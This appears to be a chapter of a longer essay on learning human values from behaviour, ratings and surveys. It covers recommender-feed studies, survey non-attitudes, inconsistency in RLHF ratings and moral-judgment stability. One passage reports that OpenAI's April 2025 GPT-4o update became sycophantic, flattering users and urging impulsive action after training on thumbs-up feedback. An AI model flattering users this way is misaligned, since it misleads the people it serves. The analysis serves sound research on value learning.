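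Their model divides a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side, which they call system 1 and system 2. Each video has a probability p of appealing to Ruth's impulsive side, and when it does, she goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to stop. That side gets an average value v from each video until it has had enough, and after each video there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every video also costs her W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing, which at one in the morning is sleeping. If she opens the app, then on average

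benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos she wants, and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough, which make her lose sleep and give her nothing. If the benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1. In the first five rows below, q is 0.9, so she wants ten videos. In the last row, the videos hold her reflective interest for longer, and q is about 0.93.

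| Feed | p | Videos wanted | Videos watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on impulse | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Some pull | 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Strong pull | 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Stronger still | 0.833 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Too strong | 0.85 | 10 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |
| Longer interest, no pull | 0 | 14 | 14 | 7 |

The company sees only how many videos she watched. She would watch 14 videos on either of two of these feeds, but one is worth seven times as much to her as the other. If engineers keep increasing the feed's pull, her viewing will climb from 10 videos to a peak of 15, when the feed is worthless to her, and then stop altogether, as happens with users who suddenly delete their accounts.

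Engagement isn't always this misleading. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the greatest possible benefit if none of the content appeals much to impulse and all of it is about equally worthwhile. With some content, a little more appeal to impulse also comes with more benefit. But engagement can mislead even when impulse plays no part, for example when a plumber uses twelve clips to show a repair that needed only one.

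A survey could help tell these cases apart. If Ruth says she meant to watch 10 videos and the log shows 14, the four extra videos imply that p is about 0.8. But this relies on her report to interpret her behaviour, and the model already counts only her reflective side's benefit, which is a normative assumption like those Armstrong and Mindermann said an AI needs. The model also assumes that Ruth can predict, before opening the app, how a typical session will go. If she underestimates how strongly the feed will pull her in, she may keep opening it even though it leaves her worse off.

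### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for such a gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. This second set provides a baseline, because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets whatever the algorithm does.

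Each participant then saw both sets shuffled together and answered questions about every tweet. The researchers measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers varied in the chronological set. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or to the reader's own side, by 0.24 SD on each measure, and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents, by 0.17 SD. The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because platforms want people to come back. Readers felt a little happier, by 0.12 SD, but also angrier, by 0.27 SD.

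Participants also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Over all tweets, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 SD, a result in favour of engagement that summaries of the study tend to omit. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm's feed, so for politics, at least, time spent and stated wishes conflict.

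Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on the answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's top ten out of about twenty. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the ones the algorithm chose. But almost all the improvement in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed at about the same level. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell much further, and readers did not get more tweets from their own side.

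The algorithm had picked about half of those twenty tweets, so participants may have seen few civil tweets from opponents that they could say yes to. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. Still, asking people what they want may not produce values everyone can admire, because some people want to see the other side insulted and will say so.

### Values on X

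Wanting to see a post is different from sharing the values it expresses. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied whether users share the values expressed in posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, matched to national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how important they found each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A browser extension collected their "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they had chosen. A language model trained on human ratings scored the posts for the 19 values, and the researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in "For You".

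They compared the results with each person's own values by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The values in posts from followed accounts correlated moderately with people's own, at 0.302. The values that the algorithm amplified correlated weakly and negatively, at −0.150, which means it tended slightly to amplify values that people ranked lower. This estimate is precise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.169 to −0.132.

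The figure was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans, and in a replication it was −0.199 and +0.037. The gap between the parties therefore looks reliable, but there is hardly any relationship for Republicans. The algorithm favoured posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and demoted posts about caring and concern for others. The calculation seems to compare everyone with the same list of amplified values. If so, the −0.150 doesn't show that X had learned what each user disliked, because it could arise if the feed favours the same values for everybody and Democrats rank those values lower.

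To find out why the feed might do this, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after the feeds were collected. The table shows the correlation between participants' values and the values in the relevant posts.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Amplified by the feed | −0.229 | −0.041 |

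People repost and like things that fit their values. These numbers don't fit the claim in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Replies are the exception. They made up only 6.8% of engagement but had a weight of up to 27 in the published formula. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, the algorithm shows them more of these posts, and they reply to those too.

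The evidence for the loop is thin. The engagement data contain 961 events from 149 people, so 6.8% would be about 65 replies. The amplified posts also fit Democrats' values much worse than the posts Democrats replied to, which suggests that replies are at most part of the cause. The platform as a whole may also contribute, since the posts with the most engagement overall fitted Republicans' values better. Epstein and colleagues say that the loop still needs a causal test.

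Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since supported part of the explanation, though without giving data. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Bier called the reply predictor the largest cause of people seeing posts designed to enrage them. By Bier's account, X knew that people who replied angrily were shown more of these posts, and in July 2026 it multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which cut ragebait roughly tenfold.

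### The angry reply

Ruth does answer the stranger who wants pharmacies to turn methadone patients away. She writes that these are her patients and that most of them have better manners than he does. Her reply is excellent evidence of what she values because nobody asked for it, so she wasn't trying to please a researcher. She is upset because someone has threatened something she cares about, and she gives her reason. The ranking formula, however, uses the same reply to raise the score of the next post like the stranger's.

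That may be accurate as a prediction, since she will probably reply to the next one as well, but it is a mistake to treat it as a record of her values. A value learner that took replies for approval would conclude that Ruth wants methadone patients turned away. The other data in her standpoint could outweigh this error only if they had the right sign. Giving a reply positive weight produces the same kind of reversal as in the far-fetched case of anti-rational Martin, with his wish to be run over.

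Giving every reply a negative weight wouldn't help, because people also reply to congratulate a friend on a new baby. Bier's change relies on people usually being kinder to friends. This is a better measurement model, but it will be wrong about Ruth's quarrels with her cousin. A count of replies leaves out their words, which show whether each reply is favorable or unfavorable.

Ruth might also want to see such posts, perhaps because she thinks somebody should answer them. In that case the feed would be right to show them to her, but anyone who inferred her values from them would still be wrong. This limits what we can conclude from Epstein and colleagues' figures, because a user might choose a feed full of values she rejects.

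### Feeds built on other signals

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tried ranking posts by the values in them. A language model gives each post a score from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user has a weight from −1 to 1 for each value. Each score is multiplied by the user's weight for that value, and the post's rank depends on the sum. If Ruth gives caring a weight of 1, power −1 and every other value 0, a post that scores 5 for caring and 2 for power gets 3.

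In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire on their values. Each then saw two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value they held strongly, and chose which contained more of that value. They were right in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised the resulting feed 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more.

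So the method does roughly what it is meant to do, though many people can barely tell when it uses several values at once. The experiments didn't test whether anyone preferred the new feed or was better off with it. Among the 47 people who could move all the sliders, the order of the new feed had almost no correlation with X's (0.06). Shuffling the posts would also give a correlation near zero, so that figure alone doesn't show, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude, that current algorithms don't reflect what users want to see. The scoring also gives 0 both to posts that contradict a value and to posts unrelated to it, so on caring alone the stranger's attack on methadone patients would score the same as a soup recipe.

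People's slider settings matched their questionnaire answers only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.39. Some of the mismatch is surely noise, but people may also want a feed to do something other than reflect their values, as Ruth could value tradition and still not want to read about it in her feed.

Sliders also require people to know what they want before they start scrolling. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, distinguish stated preferences, which people can give on demand, from reflective preferences, which they work out by thinking about their goals and habits over time. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts lets users write down what they want to see more of or avoid, and asks them brief questions while they watch. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it offers to add video games to the list of things to avoid.

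Fifteen people tested Compass for ten days, eight with the full system and seven with a version without the prompts. People with the prompts revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the other seven made one revision in total (an average of 0.14). One of the seven forgot that the system existed. Videos matching what people had asked to see made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass and 20.3% without it. The share of videos they had asked to avoid did not differ significantly.

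These figures are only suggestive because they come from 15 people at a university, and part of the gain came from software that inserted matching videos directly. Compass also steers YouTube's algorithm by simulating engagement on the user's behalf, so it improves the behavioural record by adding things the user never did. The preferences people wrote were mostly about topics, such as the Beatles or New York restaurants, and seldom about how long or how compulsively they watched, so Ruth could get better videos from Compass and still lose sleep.

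In the third attempt, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), young American adults first had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then built an ideal feed by dividing ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much of each they wanted. The researchers interviewed those who had reacted to low-quality news but given it one coin or none, and analysed interviews with 20 of them. Because they excluded the four people who showed no such gap, the study can't show how common the gap is.

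In the interviews, participants chose an invented person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and arranged a feed for that person from 15 posts. Their feeds put reliable sources first and resembled a ranking by engagement even less than random feeds did. They also kept about as much political variety as the engagement ranking, whereas ranking by stated preference in Milli and colleagues' simulation removed opponents' posts. Variety was easy to achieve because the researchers had included posts from both sides, but it may also be easier to prescribe opposing views for an invented activist than to read them yourself. Kim and colleagues used invented people partly so that participants would feel less need to look good. The resulting feeds are closer to an impartial judgment about what feeds should be like than to a record of what each participant values.

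### Is behaviour more honest?

All these studies compare feeds or behaviour with what people report, so a defender of engagement data can ask why the reports should be the standard. Economists have usually trusted choices more, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, because answers may fail to predict what people do and respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. This is easy to do on a questionnaire about values, where few people will admit that they like ordering others about. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' first experiment, power was one of the leading values tested for only 4 of the 141 participants, compared with 84 for independent thinking. Those answers may be accurate, but participants who cared more about power would have answered the same way.

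The same suspicion applies to the good match between reposts and reported values, because reposts are public. If people use both reposts and questionnaires to present the person they would like to be, the two will agree, but that won't show that either is sincere.

What people return to in private can reveal things they wouldn't say. Suppose Martin tells everyone that he has no time for religion, but he listens to choral evensong on his headphones every Sunday night. His viewing log would show this, which a survey would miss. Conduct can also be better than stated principles, as Huck Finn's was. Even in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's reflective side decides whether to open the app, so coming back week after week is better evidence of benefit than staying for a long time. But returning shows only that the user thinks she gets some benefit, and the model assumes she is right.

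*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. With the second kind, they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Defenders of engagement are right that people really did enjoy the tempting articles. But paying and returning are also behaviour, so whether behavioural data favour actual or ideal preferences depends largely on which behaviour a company counts.

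Neither self-reports nor behaviour is more reliable in general. Reports are least reliable where the truth is embarrassing or one answer is plainly more respectable, and behaviour is least reliable where content is hard to stop watching or provokes people into responding. For a constructivist, Ruth's report that she doesn't endorse her late-night viewing has an authority that the log lacks, because on several of the accounts endorsing something is part of valuing it. But this holds only if she means what she says, and a log can give us reason to ask again, as the evensong case shows. A value learner could show Martin the log of his Sunday nights and ask what they mean to him. He might say that he just likes the music, which could be true, or he might be so embarrassed that he stops listening.

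## Ratings and quick judgments

A company can ask people what they think instead of guessing what their clicks mean. It usually asks for something quick, such as a thumbs up or down, a star rating or a score out of 100, because it wants many answers and considered ones take time. RLHF relies largely on answers like these. But people feel pressure to say something when they are asked, as Ruth did when she answered the pop-up by giving the delivery app five stars.

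### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse analyzed a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered at random. For a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as electric power and housing, Converse supposed that people either had a fixed opinion or picked an answer at random. If so, everyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, and their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. The data matched this prediction almost perfectly. The match was looser on other questions, which suggests that some people had really changed their minds.

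Converse's 1964 paper made this kind of answer famous as the "non-attitude", an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results dramatically. But Converse also found some stable attitudes, such as loyalty to a political party, which changed much less than opinions about policy did. *Belief Systems Today*, a later assessment of his work, argues that researchers should pay at least as much attention to attitudes that people hold with conviction. Ruth, for example, may have no opinion on who should own power stations but a very firm one on methadone.

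A person can also give unstable answers because she has several conflicting thoughts about a question. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) propose that most people have conflicting thoughts about most political issues and answer with whichever ones come to mind first. Suppose a survey asks Ruth whether hospitals should charge for missed appointments. She says yes after a morning of no-shows, when she is thinking of the waste, but no after a phone call with her mother, when she is thinking of people who can't get a bus. Both considerations are her own, and her answer depends on which one comes to mind.

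If this is right, people should answer a question differently when its wording brings different considerations to mind. Zaller (1990) tested this in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* by varying how survey questions framed an issue. The framing changed support for policies in two of the four areas tested. Zaller also expected people to give more stable answers when the question supplied a frame, but found only modest evidence for this. Zaller has since acknowledged that a later model in the same line of work overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

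### Preferences put together on the spot

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment on gambles. When one gamble offers an excellent chance of winning a few dollars and another offers a modest chance of winning a lot more, many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second. The reversals tend to go the same way, so they aren't random. Which gamble someone "prefers" therefore depends on whether the researcher asks for a choice or a price. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the amount of money when naming a price.

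Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it on the spot to answer a question. This sense of the word has little to do with constructivism in philosophy. A constructed preference comes from a few seconds of thought, influenced by whatever stands out. It could be an input to a constructivist's procedure, though often a doubtful one, but it isn't the value the procedure produces.

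A constructivist can still use such preferences. Ruth's "yes" to charging for missed appointments is decent evidence that she minds waste, even though it is poor evidence of her verdict on the policy. An answer that reflects a non-attitude may not be evidence of anything the person cares about.

### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to the ratings developers use in RLHF. They sort responses into four types, which call for different treatment.

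| Type of response | How it comes about | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to enter something | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater assembles a view from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the item or misunderstands the scale | Repair the task or screen the raters |
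| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though it may not be fully formed | Train on it |

They propose four tests of consistency to tell these apart. A rater should give the same answer when she sees an item again later, when the item is reworded, and when its two options swap places. She should also take similar positions on different items that involve the same value. They treat an answer that changes on repetition as a sign of a non-attitude, and one that changes with the wording as a sign of a constructed preference. The tests can't detect when raters interpret a term differently. If Dee takes "helpful" to mean informative and Martin takes it to mean comforting, both can answer consistently while rating different things.

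Ghafouri and colleagues applied the tests of time and wording to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for similar items that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. By this standard, 19.9% of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent.

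In 44 of the PRISM pairs, the prompt, the reply and the model were identical, but the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an evasive answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and cowardly on the other. In one of the artefacts, a model merely repeated the user's words, and someone scored the reply 47 and then 1. The unsettled preference concerned whether an AI should agree with a political statement about insurrection.

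In PluriHarms, one person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but gave 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the requests in this pair, and in two others, as equivalent. Across the three pairs, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons.

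I doubt the reactor scores show that people lack an attitude towards nuclear accidents. The second request begins with maximising power output, which could sound like ordinary engineering to someone who doesn't know what boron does. That person may care a great deal about meltdowns but not recognise one. They would then lack knowledge of the facts, and the remedy would be to explain the request.

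### Checking the numbers

We can't use the 44 repeated cases to estimate what share of ratings are non-attitudes, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. They acknowledge this. They also classified the cases partly by type of content, reasoning that nobody has a stable preference about a greeting. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk were therefore classified as non-attitudes, so this result is weak evidence that the categories are right.

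Even the greeting's different scores have other explanations. PRISM often showed people several replies at once, so a bland "Hi there!" might get 100 beside a broken reply and 10 beside a charming one. In another case, a reply to someone's thanks for investing advice got 100 and 50. Both scores seem to come from a single conversation, and may have been given only moments apart. Giving two copies of the same sentence different scores is still odd, but the person might only be doing it because the screen seems designed for picking a winner.

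Similar prompts are a worse problem, because they may deserve different scores. In four of the seven PluriHarms pairs, the researchers expected one request to seem more harmful than the other. For example, they thought a request about gaining the trust of children under 12 was worse than one about teenagers. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons had a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction, so the raters did what the researchers thought they should. Only 31 comparisons had a gap of that size in the opposite direction.

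For PRISM, an appendix gives a rate of 54.9%, from 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold as the 19.9%. This larger pool probably matches prompts without requiring the replies to match. If so, much of the 54.9% is people giving different scores to different replies, as they would be expected to do. The paper states that a typical PRISM rater contradicted herself on more than half of her similar pairs. That claim seems to come from the larger pool, and I wouldn't rely on it.

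Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters change the overall verdict. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater:

inconsistency = variance of her scores within a theme / expected variance of the same number of her scores picked at random

A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how much a rater's scores varied. Most raters averaged below 1, so their scores had some structure. The more consistent half of raters scored requests as more harmful by an average of 13.2 points. The paper reports that filtering out the inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Traits such as age, education and politics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't remove it by screening raters for those traits.

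The appendix describes a simulation with panels of five raters. Majority verdicts changed on 17 prompts when the panels included only consistent raters, and on 11 when they included only inconsistent ones. The appendix doesn't give the total number of prompts in the simulation, so the 18.6% is hard to check. The 11 changes also matter, because they show that keeping only the supposedly worse half of the raters changes some verdicts too.

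The ratio itself can make raters look unreliable for drawing distinctions within a theme. Suppose Dee and Martin rate five requests about cruelty to animals, ranging from teasing a cat to torturing one. Martin gives all five 100 and looks perfectly consistent. Dee gives 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100 and looks unreliable because she noticed that the requests differ. Comparing the spread of each rater's scores within a theme with their overall spread stops someone who answers 100 to nearly everything from gaining much of an advantage, but it doesn't help if Martin gives 100 to anything nasty and 0 to everything else. Strict raters may therefore look consistent partly because the scale stops at 100. Filtering for consistency would then favour severe moral views over lenient or finely graded ones, so whoever does the filtering would be taking a moral position.

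### Can better statistics fix it?

One objection is that statisticians can already handle noisy raters by estimating how reliable each rater is and how difficult each item is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models could fit the data but reply that the four types of response need different treatment. We can reasonably treat a rater who chooses A over B in three-quarters of contexts as having a weak preference, but if she has no preference, estimating her reliability won't create one. They also argue that errors won't simply average out in a large dataset. Averaging removes errors that go in both directions, but here the inconsistent raters were more lenient as a group. The first reply seems right to me, but the second depends on the ratio, so the problem with the scale affects it too.

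Ghafouri and colleagues say that raters' inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording, so general inattention is a poor explanation. Even a diligent person, though, may see no reason to concentrate on something as trivial as "Hi there!". In response to the objection that repeating questions costs too much, Ghafouri and colleagues say that repeating a small subset would be informative. They also expect human judgments to remain important in safety training, personalisation and evaluation, even if developers come to rely more on other rewards.

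They leave open whether filtering or reweighting ratings would produce better reward models. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) offers some relevant evidence. Wu trained reward models on a public dataset after randomly reversing some of its labels. With 10% of the labels reversed, accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank faster, halving when about 16% of labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. A developer who watched only accuracy could easily miss the damage. Reversing the 30% of labels that were the closest calls did far more harm than reversing the 30% that were clearest.

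People's answers are also least stable when the options are close. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling (2026)* reports a small retest in which ten people compared pairs of AI responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices of "slightly better" were so unstable that the developers used only the "much better" ones to test their models. Still, neither experiment tests the filter that Ghafouri and colleagues propose. A reversed label also differs from a non-attitude, since it records the opposite of a choice someone made.

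Wu also tested whether people recognise their own choices. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers and explained each choice on a new page. For four of each participant's choices, this page presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

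If someone will defend the opposite of her choice without noticing, it's hard to see that choice as part of her standpoint. Her explanation is also a less reliable check on her rating than we might have hoped. The participants may still have had a preference a minute earlier, since they could no longer see the two answers side by side, and some of their explanations still fitted the answer they had originally chosen.

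### Who should get the kidney?

Choosing between chatbot replies rarely matters much to the rater. Moral judgments about life and death might be steadier. Two studies tested this by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people for one experiment and 82 for another. They asked each person to complete ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each session. They analysed answers from the people who completed at least half the questions, 19 in the first experiment and 52 in the second. The patients differed in, for example, how many years of life they would gain, how many people depended on them and, in the second experiment, how long they had waited. Every session included the same six pairs, with the layout changed to make them harder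 to recognise.

In the second experiment, participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 participants made the same choice every time on all six pairs. When asked to confirm each choice, participants could go back and change it, but they did so less than 2% of the time, so there is little sign of misclicks.

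Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, and each of the six repeated pairs appeared twice per session. They measured a person's response stability on each pair:

stability = times she chose the patient she chose more often / times she saw the pair

Suppose Ruth sees the same pair ten times and chooses the mother of three eight times. Her stability is 0.8, meaning she departed from her usual answer 20% of the time. The lowest possible score is 0.5, when she picks each patient equally often. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were least stable when the patients had more competing advantages.

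Unstable answers were mostly slower than stable ones. On all three controversial pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones. Keswani and colleagues also found that slower answers went with slightly less stability, although their most unstable group answered faster than the next group. Response time therefore doesn't show how much thought someone gave to a judgment. Ruth may pause because she is thinking hard, because she is stuck or because somebody has come to the pharmacy counter. A developer who gave slow answers extra weight could favour the ones people are least likely to repeat.

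Both teams used each person's choices to estimate how much weight she gave to each feature, and then calculated a score for each patient. The closer the two scores, the less stable her answers tended to be. In the 2024 study, the number of features on which the patients differed mattered less than how close their scores were. For example, people's answers were 99% stable on one easy pair that differed on all five features.

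### A change of mind or a slip?

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They trained a separate model on each session and had the models predict choices for all possible pairs. In the second experiment, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on about 73%. More than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions could come from the modelling, rather than from people changing their moral outlook from one day to the next. Even models of an artificial participant who always followed the same rule agreed only 89% of the time, because a session of 60 answers isn't enough to recover the rule exactly.

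Keswani and colleagues compared 147 people whose answers and models were both relatively stable with 153 people for whom neither was. Models trained on individuals had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because if Ruth gives both possible answers to the same question, a system that always predicts one of them must sometimes be wrong, even if it has modeled her perfectly. For the unstable group, the models also got worse over time after three of the four sessions used to train them. This decline is harder to explain as slips that are equally likely on any day.

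Keswani and colleagues ask which preference an AI should follow when someone's answers change. It could follow the earlier one, the later one, some mixture or neither, and the right choice depends on why the answers changed. For instance, the more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, but their choices alone don't show why. They may have grown tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, which would be a reason to trust their early answers. Or they may have worked out what they thought, in which case the later answers are better.

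The unstable participants kept using many features and changing how much weight they gave each one. They may not have formed a view yet, or they may have thought each case should be judged on its own merits. Some may just have been answering erratically. Engineers can give recent choices more weight or discount random errors, but to choose between these methods they have to decide what kind of change has occurred. Rawls could avoid this problem by leaving out judgments that competent people don't share over time, but a system that has to help allocate kidneys can't leave out all the difficult patients.

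Suppose Ruth first favours patients with children, then a week later favours those who have waited longest, because she has remembered a childless man who kept being passed over. For a constructivist, the new judgment has a good claim to replace the old one if it fits better with the other things she values and she stands by it. It has no such claim if she chose differently because the waiting time happened to be at the top of the screen. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. That seems right, although Wu's participants readily gave reasons for choices they had never made.

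People's judgments may be more or less stable than these studies found. The participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients rather than doctors responsible for real ones. They also answered over days or weeks, while a person might take years to change her mind about what she owes strangers.

### Thumbs up for flattery

Even a sincere rating can mislead a developer about what someone values. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which made it noticeably more flattering. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and it believes the new signal and other changes together weakened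 the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured flattery specifically. OpenAI followed the users' ratings and released the model, then began withdrawing the update three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from OpenAI, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI later called the decision to release the model wrong.

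OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and the company changed several things at once, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the episode illustrates a problem that retesting wouldn't reveal. Suppose Ruth writes an angry letter to her manager and ChatGPT tells her it's magnificent. She gives the reply a thumbs-up, means it, and might do the same tomorrow. Her rating expresses pleasure at the praise, or perhaps relief that somebody is on her side. It doesn't express the judgment that an assistant ought to praise bad letters, and she might be appalled to learn that the company had used ratings like hers to train it to do so.

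A thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't show which of these questions the user was answering. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so disapproval may be easier to interpret than approval. Even then, someone has to find out whether the user objected because the answer was false or because it was true but unwelcome.

### Which ratings carry an attitude?

A rating is most likely to express an evaluative attitude when the rater cares about the matter, understands what she is rating and has a clear preference. The easy kidney cases probably meet these conditions for most people, and so do many choices of "much better", but a score for a greeting probably doesn't. Ratings of the reactor requests could meet them if the raters knew what the requests would do. In each case the attitude may be narrower than the developer assumes, as with Ruth's pleasure at being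 praised.

Consistency can't establish that a rating expresses an evaluative attitude. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens (2026)*, people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again after a long delay, in the opposite order. No repeated rating moved by more than one point, but judging two texts to be alike isn't valuing either of them. Someone who always picks the longer answer because she wants to finish early will also be consistent. Some of the most consistent participants in the kidney studies may have had a firm conviction about who deserves to live, while others may have relied on one feature to get through 60 pairs quickly. On one of Keswani and colleagues' three measures, the more consistent participants' accounts of which features mattered matched their choices less well than other participants' accounts did.

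A real attitude also doesn't have to produce consistent ratings. Ruth may be torn, as Huck Finn was, or she may have changed her mind since last week because she took the question seriously. She may also have a settled moral judgment that two patients have equally good claims. But the kidney studies made people choose one patient, so she would pick the first on some days and the second on others, and her stability could fall to 0.5. Someone who didn't care who got the kidney could have the same score. Separate buttons for "equal claims" and "no opinion" would let the two of them give different answers.

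## Written text as a record of values

If the kidney studies had included a text box, Ruth could have written that both patients had an equal claim, and why. People also write a great deal that no researcher asked for, and language models can process all of it. A value learner might therefore collect as many reasoned statements as companies now collect clicks.

Suppose Ruth messages Dee: "I'll do Christmas again because of your kids, but not if Mum's ill." The rota shows only that Ruth worked. Her message also gives her reason and a condition under which she would refuse, so a reader wouldn't conclude that she likes Christmas shifts. Writing also contains what philosophers call thick terms, such as "cruel" and "loyal", which describe and evaluate at the same time. If Ruth calls a manager's decision "cruel" rather than just "wrong", we learn that she opposes it because she thinks somebody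 suffered and the manager didn't mind.

### From the sentence to its author

In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues explicitly base their measurement model on the assumptions that writing is a behavior of its author and that a reference to a value in a text expresses that value. The second assumption often fails in ordinary writing.

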